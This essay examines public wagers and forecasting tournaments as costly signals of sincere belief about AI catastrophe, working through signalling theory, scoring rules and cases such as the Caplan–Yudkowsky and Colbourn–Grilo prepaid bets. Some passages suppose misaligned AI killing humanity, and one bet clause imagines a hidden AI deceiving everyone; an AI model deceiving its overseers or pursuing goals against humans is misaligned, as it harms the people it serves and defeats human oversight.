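# Public bets and forecasting tournaments as costly signals about AI risk

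## What a costly signal is, and why people ask for one on AI risk

A costly signal is an act that gives observers information because a pretender would lose too much by copying it. Economists use the idea to explain why employers look at degrees, and biologists have used it to explain the peacock's tail. In debates over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, people appeal to it whenever they tell an opponent to put money behind a claim. The challenge usually takes one of two forms. In a public wager, two people who disagree stake money on whether an event will happen by a set date. In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to the possible answers to a list of questions, and the organisers score their forecasts.

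People issue the challenge because claims about AI risk differ widely and nobody can yet check them. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making models pursue the goals their makers intend, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, AI systems with the wrong goals will stop people from going about normal life, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a war. Wennerberg (2026) quotes both in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* By contrast, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told an interviewer that such prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality" and come from a "doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism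 Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) says nobody knows whether AI will become an agent of mass destruction.

People dismiss the warnings for two different reasons. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg also quotes, calls the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype the companies' products. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly describes the story as one the AI industry has imposed. On this view, those giving the warnings have a motive to do so whether or not they believe them. Sankar, by contrast, thinks they believe the warnings as wholeheartedly as members of a sect believe their doctrine, and that they are wrong.

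Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was answering the charge of hype when he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His assurance does little to answer the other charge, that such warnings are mistaken, because many past apocalypse warnings were also sincere. Aleteia's *Should we be afraid of AI destroying us in the next decade?* (2026) quotes him in full and then remarks that his claim brings to mind every apocalypse warning ever made, including the one about the millennium computer bug.

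Tone isn't much evidence of sincerity either. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger reported possible extinction as if it were a fun fact about the office, and that Shlegeris buried his report under dry qualifiers, yet still takes both to be sincere. An actor could fake the seriousness that Wennerberg found missing. The same doubt applies to sceptics. Sankar calls the danger a fantasy, but his company sells AI software, and he loses nothing at the time by saying so. So observers on both sides look for a sign of sincerity that is hard to fake.

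### The separating condition

The standard account of how an act can carry information this way comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). It describes an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is when hiring and may need a while to find out. The employer sees only outward attributes, some of which the applicant cannot change. Spence reserved the word "signal" for attributes the applicant can acquire at a cost, such as education. That cost includes time and mental strain as well as money.

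His worked example has two groups of applicants. A Group I member is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II member is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I member *y* and a Group II member *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anybody with at least a threshold amount, *y\**, and 1 to everybody else. Nobody gains by stopping partway to the threshold or going past it, so each applicant gets either no education or exactly *y\**.

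- Someone in Group I who acquires it ends up with 2 − *y\**, against 1 for not bothering, and so stays away if *y\** is more than 1.
- Someone in Group II ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, and so goes ahead if *y\** is less than 2.

If the threshold is between 1 and 2, the employer can sort applicants perfectly by education, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. At a threshold of 1.5, the education would cost someone pretending to be in Group II 1.5 for a gain of 1, while it costs a real Group II applicant 0.75 for the same gain. At 0.8 everyone gets the education, so the employer learns nothing from it, and at 2.5 nobody gets it.

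The separating condition is that the act must cost a pretender more than the pretender gains from it, and cost a genuine person less than the genuine person gains. An act that costs everyone the same and benefits everyone the same can't distinguish the two, because either everyone performs it or no one does. Spence adds that a signal can be informative about one ability and useless about another, since its cost may vary with the first and not the second. This matters a good deal for AI risk.

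In Spence's model, job seekers need costly signals because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth. Someone who publishes forecasts every year can build that reputation, but someone who issues a single warning about the end of humanity cannot. Spence's employer also eventually learns how good each worker was and adjusts how they interpret the signals. Nobody has had that feedback about AI catastrophe, so no observer can have learned from experience which signals tend to accompany a correct warning.

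Biologists arrived at a related idea by studying mate choice. A peacock's tail makes him easier for predators to see and hinders his movement. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that peahens prefer long plumes because only the best males can survive with such a handicap. A peahen with this preference would be choosing among males who had already passed a test that bluffers fail. He offered this as a possibility worth considering and said that his examples did not prove it.

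Signals stay honest when honest and dishonest signallers face different costs or benefits. A gang tattoo, for example, is a reliable mark of loyalty because it may get a defector killed, though it does a loyal member almost no harm. Popular retellings of costly signalling often take the wrong lesson from the handicap principle, that the more someone has sacrificed, the more we should believe them. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) reviews four decades of the theory and concludes that it should be abandoned. It reports that in later models, the costs honest signallers actually bear are neither necessary nor sufficient to keep signals honest.

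We can judge a sacrifice as a signal of belief by asking how much someone without that belief would have given up by doing the same thing. Resignations are hard to judge this way because someone who was happy in the job gives up much more by quitting than someone who was about to leave anyway, and outsiders seldom know which was the case.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich adapted the idea to religion, calling his version credibility-enhancing displays. In his account, people pick up beliefs from others who seem successful or knowledgeable, and they give more weight to a belief when the person professing it does things that would make no sense without it. Churchgoers who put money in the collection plate make their faith more believable to the people in the next pew, who may then adopt both the faith and the habit of giving. Spence described how observers use such acts to sort people, while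 Henrich described how the acts help a belief spread, which they can do equally well whether the belief is true or false.

This makes it hard to rebut Sankar with a costly act, because sincere costly acts are what one would expect from religions and doomsday cults. If the charge is that the people warning about AI risk are a sect, a large donation or a ruined career is about as consistent with the charge as with the defence.

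### Odds and implied probability

One large advantage of a bet over a sacrifice is that it comes with a number. Suppose a believer has a credence (personal probability) of 30% that some AI milestone will arrive by the end of next year, and a sceptic puts it at 5%. They agree on odds of 9 to 1, with the believer staking $10, the sceptic staking $90, and the winner taking both.

The bet's implied probability is the credence at which it breaks even. The believer wins $90 with probability *p* and loses $10 with probability 1 − *p*, so the bet breaks even when 90*p* = 10(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10%. In general, the implied probability is the stake of the person betting that the event will happen divided by the total pot. Anyone whose credence is above 10% should expect to profit from the believer's side, and anyone below it from the sceptic's.

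The believer expects to gain 0.3 × $90 − 0.7 × $10 = $20 from this bet, and the sceptic expects to gain 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $90 = $5. Someone who claims to be alarmed but privately gives the milestone a 2% chance would expect to lose $8 on the believer's side (0.02 × $90 − 0.98 × $10 = −$8). Someone who scoffs in public but privately gives it a 40% chance would expect to lose $30 on the sceptic's side. By the bettors' own estimates, the bet has a cost only for those who misrepresent their beliefs, which is the pattern Penn and Számadó describe.

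But the separating condition still applies. If looking worried is worth more than $8 to the pretender, in attention, donations or speaking invitations, he will take the bet and the observer will learn nothing. Raising both stakes a hundredfold increases the expected loss to $800, which deters more people. The stake needed also depends on wealth, so one that separates sincere graduate students from pretenders may not work for billionaires.

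A single bet also shows only that the believer's credence is above 10%, since a person at 11% and a person at 90% would both accept it. To narrow the range, someone has to offer her progressively worse odds until she declines. This method assumes that the bettors care about expected dollars, that an agreed test will settle the bet, and that the loser will be around to pay. Bets on human extinction need a different contract because they violate the last assumption.

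### The Brier score and the superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, each participant states a probability, and a formula scores it once the outcome is known. The best-known formula, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting (Brier 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). In its common form, the score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score.

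Take the same two people and the same milestone:

| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Sceptic | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

If the milestone doesn't arrive, the sceptic scores better. But even the believer gave that outcome a 70% chance, so the result of one question is weak evidence about which of them is the better forecaster. Judging that requires averaging their scores over many questions.

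The attraction of the Brier score is that it leaves a forecaster no reason to shade the truth. Suppose your real credence is *q* and you state *p*. Your expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on what you state. The term before it is zero when you state what you believe, and grows as your stated probability moves away from your belief in either direction. The believer at 30% expects a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.2725 if she says 5% to sound sober, and 0.30 if she says 60% to sound urgent.

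Statisticians call such a rule proper. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the forecast they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. (They write it so that higher scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both conventions are in use.)

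A scoring rule can easily fail this test. If a rule scores people by the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the expected score is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), where *q* is a person's credence and *p* is the forecast they state. For any credence below one half, this score is lowest, and so best, when the stated forecast is 0. A person who believed AI catastrophe had a 10% chance would therefore get the best expected score by saying it was impossible.

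The Good Judgment Project used scores of this kind to identify its superforecasters. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the project with thousands of online volunteers, and it won a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters each year and put them together in teams for the next. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that these teams significantly outperformed every other group. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, says the project as a whole won by a wide margin each year because it learned sooner than its rivals how to move its forecasts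 close to certainty in the right direction.

Some of the top 2% in any large group of forecasters will only have been lucky, and their scores should fall back toward the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers and her co-authors, reports that this expected decline did not occur for two years running, across hundreds of questions. That is good evidence of skill at the kind of question IARPA asked, but it leaves open whether the skill carries over to forecasting human extinction. That question became pressing in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had both superforecasters and specialists forecast that risk.

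### Sincerity, confidence and accuracy

People who demand that someone bet, or show a track record, tend to run together three properties that can come apart.

Sincerity is whether a person holds the credence she states. Confidence is how high that credence is, so two people can sincerely give the same event 5% and 60%. Accuracy is whether a person's credences match how often the events she forecasts happen. A publicist who predicts a milestone to please investors, while privately doubting it will arrive, is insincere even if the prediction comes true. A prophet who sells his house because he wrongly believes the world is about to end is sincere and very confident but inaccurate.

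Claims about AI risk tend to leave out the speaker's confidence, because so many of them use the word "could". Coxon's statement that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is compatible with a credence of 2% or 80%. Hubinger gave a figure, "above 10%". If he means 12%, he thinks it 88% likely that AI will not have killed everyone by 2036, which both his critics and his allies sometimes miss. Human survival to that date would be only slight evidence against his estimate, but much stronger evidence against an estimate of 90%.

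A bet with a large enough stake is evidence that the bettor is sincere, and its odds imply a lower or upper limit on the probability the bettor assigns to the event. Once settled, the bet adds one data point on the bettor's accuracy. A tournament forecast gives an exact probability, and a proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to report it honestly, provided the question will eventually be resolved. Judging a forecaster's accuracy well requires many resolved questions, and the results apply mainly to similar questions.

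Marx and Ball doubt the motives of people who warn about AI risk, so a bet could in principle change their minds. Sankar already grants that these people believe their warnings. To persuade him, someone would have to show that the warnings are right, or at least that the people making them have been right about related questions more often than he has. Likewise, a sceptic who takes the other side of a bet for a serious sum shows that he believes AI is harmless, but doesn't yet give anyone a reason to agree.

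## What a bet shows about the person who makes it

In autumn 2012 the statistician Nate Silver, whose forecasts ran on the *New York Times* website, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. The television host Joe Scarborough thought the race was 50-50 and called him a partisan "joke". Silver offered to bet him $1,000 on Obama, later $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. The newspaper's public editor scolded Silver for it. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended him in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with Tyler Cowen. The title has been a slogan for betting on one's beliefs ever since.

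### The case for betting

Tabarrok argues that willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. When people have to bet on what they say, those who talk confidently without knowing whether it is true lose more on average than those who know their subject. In his argument, the bluffers' losses are a tax they pay to the knowledgeable.

The prospect of losing money deters only bluffers who know they are bluffing. A badly informed pundit who expects to win will still bet. He loses money later, but when he makes the bet, observers can't tell him from an expert.

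Tabarrok also answered the complaint that a bet would give Silver an interest in an Obama victory. If Silver believed his model, he should have been willing to take either side at the model's odds, then between 3 and 4 to 1, and a coin toss could have decided which. Better still, the newspaper could have bet part of his salary on a randomly chosen side and told him which only after the election, so that he had a reason to be accurate but none to favour a candidate. The bet Silver actually offered, at even odds, showed only that he thought Obama more likely than not to win.

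Robin Hanson, now a colleague of Tabarrok's at George Mason University, had made a more ambitious case two decades earlier. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complains that academics earn rewards for telling a story that insiders like, whether or not it turns out to be right. He argues that in a fairer system, researchers would choose how much of their reputation to stake on a claim. They would gain if it later won out, gain more if few others had backed it, and lose if it failed. Bets already work this way, so he wants scientists to make them, ideally in open markets where prices would show the current consensus. For example, if a ticket that pays $10 when a claim proves true sells for $3.20, the traders collectively give the claim about a 32% chance.

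His example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance that geologists would come to accept his theory. His opponents could not then have suppressed him by silence or ridicule alone, because they would have had to let that figure stand or bet money to push it down.

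Hanson's scheme needs opinions to converge eventually so that a judge can settle the bets. He thinks most scientific questions qualify, but concedes that questions about morals or the nature of consciousness are harder. The prediction-market part of his idea has since had some support. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports that when Colin Camerer and colleagues tried to repeat 21 social-science experiments, a prediction market they ran beforehand did very well at picking which results would hold up. That market pooled the judgement of many traders on questions with quick answers, which is quite different from one person's bet about AI.

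Bryan Caplan, also at George Mason, made betting a personal code with his "Bettors' Oath," which commits a person to bet on any public statement when challenged or else retract it. In *What a Bet Shows*, a post on his newsletter Bet On It, he argues that nobody has time to hear out every pundit, so we need to rank them by accuracy. One bet, he says, is only slightly informative, like one tennis match, but a long record of bets is like a tennis ranking. He would ignore pundits who refuse to bet, as we would ignore self-proclaimed tennis champions who had never played in public.

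### Working back from a bet to a belief

We can add the attention that a public bet attracts to the break-even calculation. Suppose a woman has credence *p* that some event will happen. She can risk an amount *L* to win an amount *W*. Being seen to bet is worth *R* to her whatever the outcome, perhaps in new readers or in the esteem of her friends. If she declines, she neither gains nor loses, so she accepts when

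*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* + *R* ≥ 0.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*W* + *L*) ≥ *L* − *R*, and therefore

*p* ≥ (*L* − *R*)/(*W* + *L*).

When *R* is zero, this is the familiar implied probability, her stake divided by the pot. Take an invented bettor who risks $100 to win $400 if an AI milestone arrives on time:

| What being seen to bet is worth to her (*R*) | Lowest credence at which she accepts |
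|---|---|
| −$50 | 30% |
| $0 | 20% |
| $50 | 10% |
| $100 | 0% |

Once *R* reaches $100, she would take the bet even if she were sure of losing it, so observers learn nothing about her credence. The negative figure is for someone who finds betting embarrassing or wrong. The blog post *Accepting Betting* (2013) is by a writer raised as a Quaker who used to answer every such challenge with "I don't bet". If our bettor felt more than $400 worth of guilt about betting, she would refuse whatever her credence, so her refusal would not be a sign of doubt.

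Observers rarely know *R*, but they can shrink its effect with Tabarrok's two-sided offer. On the other side of the same bet, she risks $400 to win $100 if the milestone doesn't arrive, and she accepts when *p* is at most (*L* + *R*)/(*W* + *L*). With *R* at $50, this ceiling is 30%. If she would take either side, her credence must lie between 10% and 30%. If the stakes go up tenfold while *R* stays at $50, the range narrows to 19–21%.

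In the model so far, the reputational gain is the same whether she wins or loses, which is generous. A commenter on Bet On It argues that in nearly all public bets the prestige of winning matters more than the money. Someone who thought an event 20% likely might turn down odds of 4.1 to 1, though the money slightly favours him, because he would probably have to concede in public. If winning brings *S* in status and losing takes away the same amount, the floor becomes (*L* + *S* − *R*)/(*W* + *L* + 2*S*). For the $100 bet with *R* at zero, an *S* of $500 raises the floor from 20% to 40%, and an *S* of $5,000 raises it to nearly 49%. As *S* grows, the floor approaches 50% whatever the odds. A public bet between two famous people may therefore reveal little more than which outcome each thinks more likely.

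People who put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or 20% would, by their own estimate, probably lose a bet on it and look foolish, so they might refuse good odds even if they are sincere. A sceptic who expects to win doesn't have this worry.

The credence a bettor needs also depends on her wealth, because losing $100 is worse for someone who has only $200. If our bettor values each doubling of her wealth equally, a common assumption in economics, she needs a credence of about 39% to accept when she has $200, about 24% when she has $1,000, and barely more than 20% when she has a million dollars. So the same accepted bet is evidence of a higher credence when it comes from a poor student than when it comes from a millionaire, and the student's refusal is weaker evidence of a low credence. A contributor to Econlib, the economics site that long hosted Caplan's blog, writes that at his age and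 financial position he hardly cares about small amounts of money, so losing a $100 bet would hardly matter to someone like him.

Hanson accepts that the right size of bet depends on a person's attitude to risk and on what she already stands to gain or lose from the outcome. He proposes asking whether people have staked an amount "commensurate with their wealth and the fuss they are making". To people who say they never take risks, he replies that he can hardly imagine they couldn't afford $10 a year to build a record. This reply is persuasive for a record of many small bets, but not for a single $10 bet.

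The money may also be worth more to the bettor in one outcome than in the other. The economist Noah Smith makes this objection to Tabarrok in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He argues that people mistakenly judge the risk of a bet on its own instead of alongside everything else the bettor owns. His example was a 50-to-1 bet on inflation that he had made with the economist Brad DeLong. At those odds, the long-shot side breaks even with about a 2% chance of winning, but someone whose savings would lose value through inflation might take it with a 1% chance, as insurance. Stephen Hawking did something similar when he bet the physicist Kip Thorne that Cygnus X-1 was not a black hole. He thought it probably was one, but he had spent years on the theory of black holes, and if they turned out not to exist, he would at least win a magazine subscription.

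Let a dollar be worth *m* times as much to the bettor if the event happens as if it doesn't. Leaving reputation aside, she accepts when *p*/(1 − *p*) is at least *L*/(*mW*). For the $100 bet, the lowest probability at which she accepts falls from 20% to about 11% if *m* is 2, and rises to 33% if *m* is one half. A programmer who fears losing her job to AI has an *m* above 1 and might reasonably bet on fast progress that she doesn't expect. An engineer with shares in an AI company might reasonably bet against fast progress that he does expect.

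If *m* is zero, no credence is high enough to make the bet worthwhile. Anyone asked to stake money on human extinction is in this position, so such bets have to pay the believer first. In 1990, Hanson doubted that many people would bet on nuclear war destroying most of civilisation, since they might not trust the banks to last. He also thought few would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. People now make both kinds of prediction about AI.

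### Sincere and wrong

The radio preacher Harold Camping taught that the Rapture, in which God would take the faithful up to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered some of his followers choices between $5 immediately and larger amounts, up to $500, payable after the 21st. They made the same offers to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the Second Coming but set no date for it.

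Nearly all of Camping's followers took $5 now, even when the alternative was $500 later. The Adventists were willing to wait for far smaller sums. Someone might take the $5 out of impatience, or because she doubts that strangers will pay later. But the Adventists presumably had the same reasons to take it, so those reasons can't explain the difference.

If *p* is a follower's credence that the date would make the later money useless, she prefers the $5 when 500(1 − *p*) is less than 5, so choosing it implies that *p* is above 99%. Few bets imply that much confidence. The prophecy failed, and Camping moved the date to October, when it failed again.

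The 99% is still open to doubt. Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as something people want to have, following Pascal's argument that belief in God is a good bet. A follower who took the $500 offer would have been admitting to herself that the prophecy might fail, and she may have given up $495 to avoid that. If so, her *R* in the formula was large. But that is very different from pretending to believe in order to impress others, and the simplest reading is that she was sincere.

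Balaji Srinivasan lost far more money, but his bet showed less about his credence. In March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was warning that the dollar was about to enter hyperinflation. He bet James Medlock, a pseudonymous Twitter user, a million dollars against one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, that a bitcoin would be worth at least a million dollars within 90 days. In early May, with the price still below $30,000, Srinivasan conceded and paid $1.5 million, more than he owed. A third went to Medlock and the rest to charity and bitcoin developers.

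We can't infer Srinivasan's credence from the terms of his bet, because its main return was attention. If he had won, he would have gained a coin worth a million dollars, so taken at face value, the bet implies a credence of at least 50%. But he could have spent his million dollars on about 38 bitcoins instead. Had the price reached a million, those would have been worth $38 million, and if it hadn't, he would still have owned them. No forecast of the price makes the bet better than buying the coins, so he must have valued the publicity. He more or less agreed, describing the loss as money he had burned to sound an alarm, and he may well have been sincerely alarmed.

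### One win and a long run of wins

The most famous bet of this kind was between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich expected a growing population to run short of resources, while Simon expected human ingenuity to keep making them cheaper. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

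Simon's win depended on when the bet started. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet over other ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices vary a lot, and they happened to be high when the bet began. Many people have cited Simon's win as proof that he was right about population and resources, but with the same theory and the same sincerity he would have lost in many other decades.

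The metals also stood in for a much larger disagreement. Ehrlich had predicted mass famine, and the price of tungsten has little bearing on that. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 further bets on environmental trends. Simon refused, saying that the trends did not measure human welfare directly. He was probably entitled to refuse, but Ehrlich could have made the same objection to metal prices.

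Caplan agrees that a single win proves little, so he argues from his whole record. He had won all 14 of his bets when he wrote *What a Bet Shows*, and he later reached 20. At that point, a contributor to Econlib pointed out that the odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one. Some of the millions of people who pick stocks will have streaks like that by luck, but very few public intellectuals publish 20 bets, so luck is a poor explanation of Caplan's streak.

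The coin-toss comparison is the weak part, since many of the bets were nothing like coin tosses. In a discussion under the post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets*, one reader notes that Caplan usually bets that things will stay as they are, against people making wild claims. Another observes that nobody knows how many bets he has turned down. Caplan had won 23 bets in a row by then. Someone who accepted only bets with a 90% chance of winning would do that about 9% of the time, and with a 95% chance, nearly a third of the time. Caplan also came close to losing one. A reader at Bet On It recalls that in 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and the United Kingdom officially left 30 days after he had won.

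Caplan's record still has value, because he is plainly good at spotting overconfident people and getting them to bet, which takes judgement. But we wouldn't want to rank people by wins alone. Another reader, replying to Caplan at Econlib, describes a person who accepts 20-to-1 odds on something he thinks 10% likely. He expects to lose nine times out of ten but still make an average profit of $1.10 for every dollar staked. People who warn of unlikely disasters will therefore lose most of their bets even if their probabilities are exactly right, and somewhat complacent people will win most of theirs by betting on the status quo. A fair comparison would look at profit relative to the odds over many bets.

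### Cowen's complaint

Tyler Cowen's dispute with Caplan is the best-documented argument over what a lost bet means. In 2013 Cowen bet that US unemployment would not fall below 5% before September 2033. He would owe Caplan $10 if it did, and Caplan would owe him $1 if it didn't (Caplan 2016, *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler*). In January 2016 the rate fell to 4.9%. Caplan praised Cowen's courage in betting but added that "his extreme confidence was extremely out of place".

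Cowen risked $10 to win $1, so if he cared only about the money, he had to think his chance of winning was at least 10/11, or about 91%. But if the amusement of a public bet with a colleague was worth $10 to him, the bet made sense however unlikely he thought he was to win. We can be fairly sure that Cowen was pessimistic about jobs because he said so at length elsewhere, and the terms of a $10 bet add very little to that evidence.

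Cowen objected for a different reason, writing that losing had shown him "what is wrong with betting on ideas". He argued that bets lock people into positions, make them root for an outcome, turn an argument into a contest over status and leave the winner in a celebratory mood. He also thought the bet had measured the wrong thing. Unemployment had fallen, but the share of the population in work had barely moved, and on that evidence he felt that he was the real winner. Noah Smith sided with Caplan in *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016).

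Caplan replied to Cowen line by line at Econlib. He argued that bets lock people in only by making them state their positions clearly, and that what bettors root for doesn't matter if neither can affect the result. He also argued that a winner's victory lap is less bad than the permanent victory lap of pundits who never say in advance what would prove them wrong.

Caplan has the stronger argument overall. Cowen chose the unemployment rate in advance, and if losers can switch to a different statistic afterwards, no bet could count against anyone. The loss should lower our confidence in his forecast of the unemployment rate. Whether it should lower our confidence in his wider view of the labour market depends on how closely the two were connected, and a bet can't settle that. Cowen is also right that status gets in the way. Readers of the exchange argued over whether Caplan was gloating and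 whether Cowen was a sore loser, neither of which bears on the labour market.

One of Cowen's two older objections is that people already bet through their investments, so a pundit who could forecast the economy should be making a fortune in the stock market. Caplan answers in Econlib's *bets beat the market epistemically* that the market may already agree with him. If share prices reflect the low unemployment he expects, he has no profitable trade to make, but he can still bet against a person who disagrees. Similarly, a person who expects an AI disaster may find no share worth buying or selling, because AI companies might thrive until it happens.

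The other objection, which Caplan quotes in a 2009 post at Econlib, is that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. Caplan first thought it would tax only false ideas, but then decided that it taxes people who think out loud and refuse to back down when others offer constructive criticism. The blog post *Some points on betting* raises a subtler worry, that a betting norm may frighten people into repeating conventional views, when some of the wild claims it discourages would have turned out to be true. Hanson's answer was to demand bets only from people who assert that something is so, not from those who offer an idea as worth thinking about. Under that rule, a researcher who sketches a way that AI might go wrong would not have to bet unless they gave a date for it, but an executive who calls the whole danger a fantasy would.

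## Bets on the end of the world

A believer can't profit from an ordinary bet on human extinction, because nobody will be left to pay her if she is right. The sceptic can't lose, so his willingness to bet is no evidence of his views.

A prepaid bet solves this problem by having the sceptic pay the believer now. If humanity survives, the believer later pays back a larger sum. She can use the money before the catastrophe she expects, and the sceptic expects to be repaid because he thinks humanity will survive.

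### A bet that is also a loan

The best-known bet of this kind is between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Caplan published the terms in January 2017, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

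Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms, which are generous to Caplan. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, even if a disaster has killed nearly everyone else. The world counts as intact if nothing resembling a superhuman AI has visibly appeared, even if a hidden AI is fooling everybody. Under the terms, Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

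The economist Scott Sumner asked, in a comment on the post, how this differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Caplan had already made part of this point by describing the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would grow to $200 by 2030.

We can work out what Yudkowsky's side implies. Let *p* be his credence that AI will end the world before 2030. Let *r* be the yearly real interest rate at which he would swap money now for money in 2030 if he were certain to live to see it. A dollar in 2017 is then worth (1 + *r*)¹³ dollars in 2030, and for each dollar he receives he expects to repay 2(1 − *p*). He breaks even when the two are equal, which gives

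*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

- At *r* = 0, he needs a credence of 50%.
- At 2%, he needs about 35%.
- At 5.5%, he needs roughly zero.

At real interest rates above 5.5%, the formula gives a negative value. Someone paying 8% above inflation on a credit card would gain by using Caplan's $100 to pay down the debt, even if he thought AI was harmless.

The bet looks like even weaker evidence when compared with a bank loan. If a bank would lend Yudkowsky $100 for thirteen years at 3% above inflation, he would owe it about $147 in 2030, compared with the $200 he would owe Caplan. He would repay neither if humanity died out. So the bank loan is the better deal for him whether his credence in extinction is 5% or 95%, and only someone who can't borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation has a financial reason to prefer Caplan's offer.

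Hanson had raised this problem with Yudkowsky about ten years earlier. Yudkowsky had proposed a market in which people who expected an early apocalypse would receive an ounce of gold a year until their chosen date, and then pay back two ounces a year. Hanson replied that it would only reproduce interest rates. Those rates reflect both people's wish to have things sooner and their doubts about whether anyone will ever have to pay, and the two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky later added a note conceding that the idea didn't work.

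He also played down the 2017 bet when he made it. In a comment at Econlib, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. He had asked, half in jest, to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive. The bet, he wrote, did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". His fear of AI is not in doubt, but the evidence for it is his two decades of writing rather than this bet.

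The sceptic's side of the bet is no more revealing. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 2% a year above inflation, he expects to come out ahead if his chance of being repaid is above 65%. If he could have earned 5%, roughly the long-run return on shares, that chance must be above 94%. He calls Yudkowsky's worry "fanciful", but someone who put the risk of extinction by 2030 at 5% could have paid the same $100.

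A smaller, odder bet is more informative. Another commenter at Econlib reports that he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000 plus inflation if somebody creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives it. No bank lends on those terms, so interest rates can't explain why Yudkowsky agreed. Leaving aside the delay, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives that combination of events a 1% chance. The bet therefore sets an upper limit on the chance he gave to humanity living through a misaligned superintelligence, which is much closer to what he and Caplan disagree about.

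### Colbourn's two bets

In 2024 Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, made a much larger prepaid bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities. Colbourn thought that AI able to match humans across the board was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction over the following decade at about one in ten million a year. He sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses.

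The sum doubles in about three years and eight months, or about 21% a year above inflation. In the spring of 2024, Colbourn thought he had roughly an even chance of never having to repay, so he expected roughly to break even. He added that his investments might more than double if the world survived, and that €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much at the end of 2027.

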